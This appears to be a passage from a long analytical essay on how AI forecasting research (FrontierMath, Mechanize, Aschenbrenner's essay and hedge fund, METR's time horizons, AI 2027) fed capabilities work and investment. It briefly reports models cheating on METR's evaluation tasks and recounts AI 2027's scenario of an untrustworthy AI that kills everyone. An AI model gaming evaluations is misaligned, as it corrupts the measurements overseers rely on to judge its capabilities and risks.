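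The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company may have given the earlier model much more computing time per problem, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. But for four months, while OpenAI was raising money, anyone judging its progress by FrontierMath had to rely on a score that OpenAI had measured itself, on a test it owned.

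The dispute also matters for spillovers, because FrontierMath brought Epoch AI much closer to the development of AI than its databases had. A developer's engineers can use a hard, automatically graded benchmark as a target, whereas a forecast of training compute helps the developer plan.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, which planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could practice jobs. In each simulation, an AI agent attempts a task with ordinary software, and an automatic grader scores the attempt. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring actions more likely. The same simulation without the training step is a benchmark, so people who know how to evaluate AI systems already have much of the skill needed to train them.

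*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the founders called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. At the worldwide figure, automating all work five months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion, the sum GATE had recommended investing in 2025. All three founders co-wrote GATE. Barnett called the company a bet on the founders' view that most of AI's value will come from broad automation.

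The estimate has the same flaw as Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for its market. Both are based on current wages, but a seller of cheap automated labor would collect only a fraction of that amount.

The reaction was angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic, quoted by Dyos, saw the news as almost confirming that Epoch AI's research had been feeding directly into capabilities work. The most careful version of the charge was that safety funders had paid these researchers to study AI trends so that the world could handle AI better, and the researchers had used what they learned to speed up AI. Critics who made this version of the charge dropped an earlier claim that the funders had wanted to slow AI down.

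Barnett denied it. He said that none of the philanthropic money had gone into Mechanize, a new company with separate funding, and that the founders didn't plan to make substantial use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had no condition about slowing AI. He also rejected the idea that researchers owe lasting loyalty to the opinions of their employer's past funders.

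Nobody has produced evidence that Mechanize took money or materials from Epoch AI, so the denial should stand on both points unless such evidence appears. The denial is less convincing about knowledge, because the founders had spent years at the funders' expense studying which inputs drive AI progress and what automation might be worth, and then started a company based on their conclusions. One critic compared them to a lawyer who builds her skills and reputation at an environmental group and then moves to a timber company. She breaks no promise, but the group's donors have paid to train someone who now works against them.

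The word "traitor" implies more deception than there was. Barnett and his co-founders had argued openly for some time that the usual case for AI catastrophe is weak, and on that view faster automation makes people richer sooner. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch AI, said he too had grown more skeptical of AI risk and on balance favored faster development, while his staff held a range of views. Some donors may have funded Epoch AI in 2023 before its leaders changed their minds.

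Critics suggested that forecasting groups choose their staff more carefully. They worried that safety researchers would stop talking freely to forecasters who might use the information to start a company. An Epoch AI employee answered that people will always use what they learn for purposes they think are good, and that hiring only committed AI safety advocates would create an intellectual bubble. He thought the field would be worse off if it relied on forecasts from such a group.

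He is probably right about the forecasts. A group whose members all expect catastrophe is less likely to notice evidence against it, and governments would have good reason to distrust its data. Careful hiring wouldn't have helped here, since Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI. A rule that staff may use their knowledge only in ways their former employer approves of would also silence people who leave OpenAI over safety concerns. But his answer doesn't settle what a funder should do, because a safety foundation can read anyone's forecasts and still decline to fund research that its authors may use to speed up AI.

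### The Google deal

Some people thought in 2025 that the argument was out of proportion, because startups often announce huge ambitions and usually fail. This was harder to maintain by the following summer, when Google was negotiating a $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and talent. Mechanize had narrowed its immediate work to software engineering, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes it building simulated environments, benchmarks and graders for this work. It had raised only $9.1 million, at a valuation of $500 million, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). Its backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe.

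In August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Mechanize had about 35 people, so the price would be over $40 million per employee. The license would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could also sell to Google's rivals.

Google completed its deal with Mechanize by September 12, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize is expected to continue other business under a new chief executive. Sina repeats the $1.5 billion figure from the negotiations but gives no final price.

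Google's deal with Mechanize is the clearest case of people from a safety-funded research group attracting money for AI capabilities, because both the researchers and the buyer are identifiable. But without Mechanize, Google would most likely have spent the money on a different team. It was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, one of the most profitable uses of AI, and had made a similar deal the year before for the staff and technology of another coding startup, Windsurf. It is harder to say whether a different team would have been as good. If Google paid three times Mechanize's last valuation because few others could do the work, its founders' years at Epoch AI may have given Google something it couldn't easily have bought elsewhere.

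## Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and its hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to argue that AGI could arrive by 2027, and then started a hedge fund to invest on that forecast. A hedge fund invests for institutions and wealthy people, and can borrow heavily or bet that prices will fall. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's exchange, and then at OpenAI on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published his argument as a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024).

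### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. In the essay's opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many OOMs AI development gains each year and adds them up. Training compute had been growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2. Better algorithms were adding about as much again, so effective compute was growing tenfold a year. Four years at these rates gives

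10^(4 × 0.5) × 10^(4 × 0.5) = 100 × 100 = 10,000.

But Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027 was about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The extra factor of ten makes sense if one counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, almost five years earlier, or if compute grows by 3 OOMs, which he called plausible, instead of the 2 he called very likely. With that much effective compute, a laboratory that had needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

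He calls his third source of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that make an existing model more useful. Developers can let it reason step by step, give it tools, or train it further to follow instructions. On one set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates models, GPT-4 scored 5% after pretraining alone, 20% as released, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools. Aschenbrenner couldn't reliably convert such gains into OOMs, but he thought they were roughly as important as the other two sources.

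Aschenbrenner expected one of the largest gains to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Reasoning for millions of tokens would be like working for months. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, three months after the essay, so he was right about what developers would work on next.

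*Situational Awareness* compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and estimated that 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute separated them. Aschenbrenner concluded that another 5 orders of magnitude should produce models that outperform people with PhDs. He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought millions of copies of such a system could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

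His weakest assumption is that equal increases in effective compute move a model equally far up a human scale. The growth in compute is measured, but the school ages are an analogy fitted to only three models. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on exams, yet it couldn't work alone on a project for a day, which many of those students can do. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was "difficult and flawed", but his forecast date depends on it. If an automated AI researcher requires 7 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4 instead of 5, it arrives two years later at his rates.

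Aschenbrenner thought the delay could be much longer than that, because he expected growth to slow sharply in the early 2030s. Companies can raise spending on a training cluster from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion only once. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. He concluded that if AGI didn't arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off. If this argument is right, investors could see the boom end without AGI.

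Aschenbrenner himself worried more about a shortage of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and a large public collection of web pages contained only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that labs would get around this. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions like these, which needed much more scrutiny.

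### From compute to chip orders

Aschenbrenner estimated that 2 more OOMs of compute would require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and 3 more would require one costing over $100 billion. He expected clusters costing up to $1 trillion by 2030. AI developers would then buy hundreds of millions of chips a year, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have to build dozens of factories, at around $20 billion each, to make them. With memory and packaging, the total cost of this expansion could exceed $1 trillion.

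Aschenbrenner also wrote that although people with situational awareness had bought shares earlier, the AI boom was "still not even close to fully priced in". Analysts had recently expected Nvidia to earn $120 billion to $130 billion in revenue in 2025, but he thought it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia reported about $216 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

His compute forecast has also done well so far. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so growth was nearly 0.6 OOMs a year. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from there, they will reach about 1,200 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027, slightly more than the 3 OOMs he called plausible. He also expected models to match PhD-level experts, who scored about 80%, on the GPQA science questions within a generation or two. OpenAI reported 88% for o3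 in December 2024. These results test his forecasts of compute and exam scores, but his claim that such gains will produce an automated AI researcher by the end of 2027 is still open.

### A race with China

Aschenbrenner's politics should be judged separately from his forecasts, as Dubach (2026) does in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, so democracies had to build it before China did. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. In the meantime, he wanted American companies to build their clusters at home or in allied democracies. He was willing to power them with natural gas, and he proposed exemptions from environmental review and easier permits for power lines.

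Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was that AI companies better protect their model weights (a model's parameters after training) and the algorithmic knowledge used to build models. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, two years of secret improvements are worth as much as a tenfold larger cluster. He estimated that US export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, which they could roughly offset by stealing one year's algorithmic improvements.

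Aschenbrenner gave some evidence that AI companies' secrets were easy to steal. According to a US indictment, a Google employee pasted AI code into a note-taking app, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner also wrote that Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on a security scale where level 4 offered some chance of stopping the most capable governments. Raising that level would take years, so he wanted companies to start before they had anything as dangerous as AGI to protect. He predicted that if they didn't act, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but a successful theft might never become public.

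Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him over a memo that called its security protections "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI cited a leak of internal information and denied that his security concerns were the reason. Goldman (2025) reports both accounts in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*.

Some AI safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Others agreed with his predictions but, as one former colleague told Goldman, disapproved of encouraging a race with China or using excitement about AGI to raise money. If the United States announces a crash program, China has more reason to start one, and both sides have less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner recognized the danger, writing that an all-out race with China was what would happen with luck, and that the alternative was all-out war.

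His defense was that the race was coming anyway, and that a large American lead would leave time to make AI safe. If China stole an automated researcher, that time would disappear. The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to be cautious, and that China would race whatever the United States did. His examples of espionage show that China wants American technology, but not that it has a national program to build superintelligence. He also warned that America's adversaries might "wake up to AGI" in the next few years, so he apparently thought they hadn't yet. A large, public American project would probably alert them.

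"Situational Awareness" makes a stronger case for security than for racing to build advanced AI first. Criminals who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and security that keeps spies out would also help a laboratory contain a dangerous model. Companies can adopt these security measures without joining the race.

### The essay in Washington

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first, according to MeriTalk, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon involved. Aschenbrenner had compared AGI to the Manhattan Project five months earlier. Policymakers and national security officials had passed his essay around, and Ivanka Trump had praised it on social media.

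This makes some influence plausible, but no commissioner is on record as having taken the idea from him. The commission exists to study competition with China, so it was likely to see AGI as a contest with or without the essay. Commissioner Jacob Helberg justified the proposal to Reuters with the general historical point that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power.

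The recommendation didn't commit Congress to spend anything. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, when Congress and the Trump administration favored light regulation of AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright repeated the call for a new Manhattan Project in July 2025 and connected it to a revival of nuclear power, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank CSIS. An article in Lawfare argued that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and that the Apollo program, which drew on much more of American society, was a better one. By then so many people were using the comparison that it's hard to credit any one of them with spreading it.

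### The fund's first year

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), published the same month as the essay, already described Aschenbrenner as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, started at the end of 2024 with about $225 million, according to the German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). Its backers included Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Friedman and Patrick Collison later backed Mechanize. Carl Shulman, a forecaster with long-standing ties to AI safety research, became the fund's director of research.

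Some of these people knew Aschenbrenner or his work before the essay. Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading a blog post of his in 2023, and Patrick Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, is a better example of the essay's influence. He put his own money into the fund and became an adviser. He told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative", but he was also impressed that Aschenbrenner and Shulman knew the AI industry from the inside. Few other investors have said publicly that a piece of trend research helped persuade them.

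AI developers probably learned little from "Situational Awareness". One governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had written up what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. Outsiders, including some with money to invest, learned the most from it.

Aschenbrenner mostly bought shares in listed companies that supply AI developers. When an investor asked why he hadn't started a venture capital fund, he answered that AGI would affect the whole economy, so investors could fully capture the gains only in the largest and most liquid markets. In mid-2025 the fund owned shares in the chip companies Intel and Broadcom, the electricity producer Vistra, and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, and by October it managed more than $1.5 billion.

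Some of this may have been luck. Early in 2025 the fund disclosed call options on about $459 million of Intel shares. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date, so it gains value if the share price rises far enough. Intel's price rose that summer after the US government invested in the company, and Nvidia then bought a $5 billion stake. Trends in training compute don't predict either event, so a profit on Intel is weak evidence that the AGI forecast is right.

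The fund's response to DeepSeek is better evidence of skill. The Chinese developer released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, and many investors sold AI shares because they thought developers might need fewer chips. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been following the company and bought shares instead. A large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst there said, "Leopold says it's fine." If this is true, his opinion was already influencing other investors.

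### Borrowed money and the July 2026 collapse

The fund gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. By then, memory-chip makers accounted for more than half of its disclosed holdings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. Its largest positions included the memory-chip makers Sandisk and Micron, as well as TSMC, the power-equipment company Bloom Energy and the data center operator Nebius. The fund had also borrowed heavily to buy shares.

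Suppose a fund has $1 from its investors and borrows $3 to buy $4 of shares. If the shares rise by 10%, it makes 40 cents, a return of 40%. If they fall by 25%, it has nothing left. If they fall by 10%, it has $3.60 of shares and still owes $3, which leaves 60 cents. It then holds six times its own money in shares. If its banks allow only four times, it has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of its holding, and repay part of the loan. A bank's demand for more cash or collateral is called a margin call, and selling shares to meet it can push prices down further and trigger another.

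*Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* describes similar leverage, with four dollars in shares for each dollar of capital. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of slightly higher leverage, with three to four dollars borrowed for each dollar of capital.

In July 2026 investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Some memory shares fell by 30%, and chip companies had their worst month since 2002. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against those shares, expecting that he would have to sell. Banks issued margin calls, and his selling drove prices down further. His bets against software companies such as Adobe also lost money, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Days earlier he had reported the 439% gain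 and invited investors to add money by August 1.

Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell through. On July 30 Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of his public shares at more than 10% below the market price. Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders, closed his bets on falling prices and kept his private investments. He told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July, and compared the events to a bank run. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* reports that the shares he had sold rose by 20% or more the same day.

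The fund's size before its losses is unclear. CNBC reported peak assets of $45 billion, but the Financial Times, as cited in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), reported more than $20 billion under management before the crisis. The larger figure may include loans. If investors neither added nor withdrew money, the reported 67% loss, which left $10 billion, implies that the fund started with about $30 billion of its own capital. But a fund with that much capital and fourfold leverage would hold far more than $45 billion, so at least one of these figures is wrong or measures something else.

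Most of that size must have come from later investors and the gains on their money. At the reported returns, the original investors' $225 million would have grown to only about $3.6 billion by the end of June 2026.

### Who made money

The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reconciles the two figures by compounding the first-half gain with the later loss. The same calculation shows how much depended on when someone invested. This is what $100 would have become:

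| Date | Invested at the start of 2025 | Invested at the start of 2026 | Invested at the start of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $293 | $100 | – |
| End of June 2026 | $1,579 | $539 | $100 |
| End of September 2026 | $553 | $189 | $35 |

Someone who joined in July would need a 186% gain to get back to $100. So the fund's return for the year is a poor guide to its investors' total earnings, especially if many joined late.

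In a letter dated November 24, Aschenbrenner stood by his view of AI and blamed the way he had built the fund, writing that borrowing had turned a setback into a disaster. He's right that the July losses don't refute his forecast. Developers were still building data centers, and a forecast about 2027 doesn't predict share prices in a particular month. But the previous year's gains don't confirm the forecast either, since shares can rise because other investors share his view.

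The trade was unsound even if the forecast turns out to be right. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that his error bars were large and that progress might stall. Someone who believes this shouldn't borrow so much that a 25% fall in prices could ruin him, especially when the gains he expects are years away and his banks can demand cash within days. An investor holding the same shares without loans would have had a bad month but still owned them when they recovered.

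### Rebuilding

By the end of September the fund was buying shares again. A November 16 filing shows nine positions worth about $1.58 billion in total, according to Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*. The largest was $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in early November. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) cites CNBC's finding that all nine positions had lost value since September, though Aschenbrenner may have sold some of them before they fell.

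Aschenbrenner was also discussing a relaunch with banks and investors, which would involve new borrowing and fundraising in 2027. The fund had grown from eight employees before the crisis to about 30 by November, and was looking for a chief risk officer. In the November letter, he promised that the fund would never again risk its survival, even if he was completely wrong about the market. He could keep that promise with a little leverage, but not with as much as he had used in July.

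Aschenbrenner called Anthropic "shockingly cheap" and projected that its annualized revenue would reach $420 billion by the end of 2027 under restrictive assumptions and $1.2 trillion under looser ones. Annualized revenue was about $81 billion in late October 2026. If it kept growing at the 45% a quarter that Anthropic had just reported, it would reach around $460 billion by the end of 2027, so even his lower projection requires that growth hardly slow any further. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for 2027 as a whole, although that isn't directly comparable with an annualized rate at year-end.

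Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in these projections because Anthropic was the fund's largest private investment. He was also due to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, in the week of the crisis.

### Did the money reach developers?

Most of the fund's trades were secondary purchases, so the money went to other investors rather than to the companies. Call options benefit a company even less than secondary purchases of its shares do. About $1.04 billion of the $1.58 billion in the September filing was the value of shares that the fund did not own but held call options on.

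The fund's purchases could still have helped suppliers indirectly by raising their share prices. The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* describes investors searching the fund's quarterly filings for the next big AI trade, so its purchases may have led others to buy. Higher share prices matter most for small data center companies that sell new shares to pay for construction. One fund's purchases probably made little difference to Micron or TSMC. In July, forced sales pushed down the shares of the same kinds of companies.

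The private investments are more likely to have paid for development. The fund backed MatX, a startup that designs AI chips, and by November it held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. It's unclear from press reports whether the fund bought this stake from Anthropic or from earlier shareholders. The fund probably paid much less than $5 billion, since Anthropic's valuation had risen about eightfold in a year. Even if Anthropic had received the full $5 billion, that would be under 4% of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026, and other investors would very likely have supplied the money.

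The essay may have influenced more investment than the fund did, because founders and investors shared it widely and could act on it without telling anyone. But by Aschenbrenner's account, the investment boom began in 2023, the year he called the "AI wakeup", and companies were already committing enormous sums before he published the essay.

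## METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 forecast

METR, the nonprofit whose tests Aschenbrenner cited, published its own measure of AI progress in March 2025. It measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. A few weeks later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Both groups worried about what such systems might do, but their work also reached people deciding what to build or buy.

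### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure meant to help developers decide what safeguards a model needs. No single benchmark stays useful for long, so the paper puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a person.

METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out a script from a list of file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It estimated the lengths of the other 21 itself.

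Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted its successes and failures with the same kind of curve that Epoch AI uses for its index:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the curve gives β and h, where β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

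A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. It also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

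The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days). If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also couldn't rule out that a system with a one-month horizon would be able to cause a catastrophe.

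### Faster growth and noisier measurements

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the trend line started:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, from 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
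| January 2026, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the slowest of these rates and almost 300-fold at the fastest. Some of the speedup comes from the new tasks. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old task set and every 131 days on the new one. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

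To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs a test set with enough tasks the model fails. By 2026 it was running out of such tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

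Cheating by models made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a horizon of about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure and over 270 hours when counting it as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

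Developers could also inflate the results without cheating in this sense. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding means that equal distances on the chart don't always represent equal improvements.

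METR released a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

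### What investors took from the chart

In early 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used METR's chart to make an explicit investment argument. In its essay *2026*, which announced that AGI had arrived, the firm called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extended METR's seven-month doubling time and calculated that agents would "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a full day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century. It told founders to start building products for that future and to sell finished work instead of software.

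METR's curve tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and that success rate is too low for reliable work. Sequoia may have partly allowed for this. When its essay appeared, the best 50% horizon on METR's chart was already almost five hours, and at a seven-month doubling time it would have reached an eight-hour working day within about five months. Sequoia instead wrote that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, and four doublings from there lead to eight hours in 2028. The essay gave no success rate for "reliably", so a founder reading it can't tell how often the agent would fail.

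The success rate matters because somebody has to find and fix the failures. In a note on misreadings of the chart, METR (2026) warned that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The example model with a one-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of under 40 seconds, if its curve held that far. METR can't check whether it does, because measuring success rates near 99% would take around 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths.

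Sequoia also applied the trend to many kinds of work. Its main example was an agent that finds candidates for a job in 31 minutes, and it listed others in law and medicine. METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can grade, unlike a shortlist of job candidates. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Another awkward result for investors is OpenAI's finding that, in a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often a model succeeded.

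Sequoia's essay is good evidence that the firm used the chart in its reasoning, but weak evidence that the chart affected investment. Sequoia cited no investment that depended on the chart, and its first example of AGI was coding agents such as Claude Code. It also thanked Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann for reviewing a draft, so it could also learn about progress from the people making the models.

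Others used the chart more loosely. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin describes engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI down, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They also presume that it convinced many people of AI's future returns, in which case it may have encouraged investment too.

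*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks of a day, a week, a month and a year, but warns that the resulting dates don't predict when customers will replace their software. This matters to anyone betting against software companies, as Aschenbrenner's fund did, because customers who can build a replacement may still not trust it.

METR has since proposed the "expenditure horizon", which a company could use in a budget much more easily than a time horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure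 horizons between $0 and $3,300. These figures come from one unusual contest, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote a forecast in 2021 that correctly anticipated much of the following four years, and OpenAI later hired him. After leaving in 2024, he assembled a team that included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who presented their forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team mainly aimed to predict what would happen, in enough detail that readers could later check the predictions. They extrapolated trends in compute and capability, ran war games to explore how governments might react, and wrote the results up as a month-by-month story.

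In the AI 2027 scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and each generation helps build the next. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the US government draws its AI companies into a role like that of defense contractors.

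The story then has two endings. In one, the leading American company finds signs that its AI is untrustworthy but keeps going because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, accepts more oversight and builds systems that people can understand and control. AI 2027 does not recommend a race, but a reader who believes the story up to the split would conclude that whoever leads in 2027 may gain enormous power.

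Vice President JD Vance seems to have mentioned AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview about the AI race with China, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, which draws on The Guardian. This suggests the forecast reached the top of the US government, but it doesn't show that any policy changed. In the business press, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) used the forecast to tell company leaders that AI was already disrupting their businesses, whatever happened in 2027.

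Jonas Vollmer, a member of the team, was also an investor at Macroscopic Ventures, which had made an early investment in Anthropic. Alexander called this a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting". The investment came before the forecast, so the forecast can't have caused it, but Vollmer's role shows how closely the people who warn about AI and the people who fund it can overlap.

### Why small assumptions move the date

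The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's chart and called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Its forecasters expect growth in time horizons to speed up, since a system as capable as people at everything would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete.

Suppose the horizon is now 8 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring it to about four working years. If every doubling takes four months, this takes 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 26 months, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. If each takes 10% more time than the last, it takes 64 months.

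There is little data for choosing between these assumptions. METR notes that changing this one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move its forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. This is the most serious criticism of the method, because the forecasters have to set the most important number by judgment. The psychologist Gary Marcus went further and called AI 2027 a work of fiction. This objection is weaker, because a scenario can be useful even if its details are invented, as these are.

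### Converting capability into revenue

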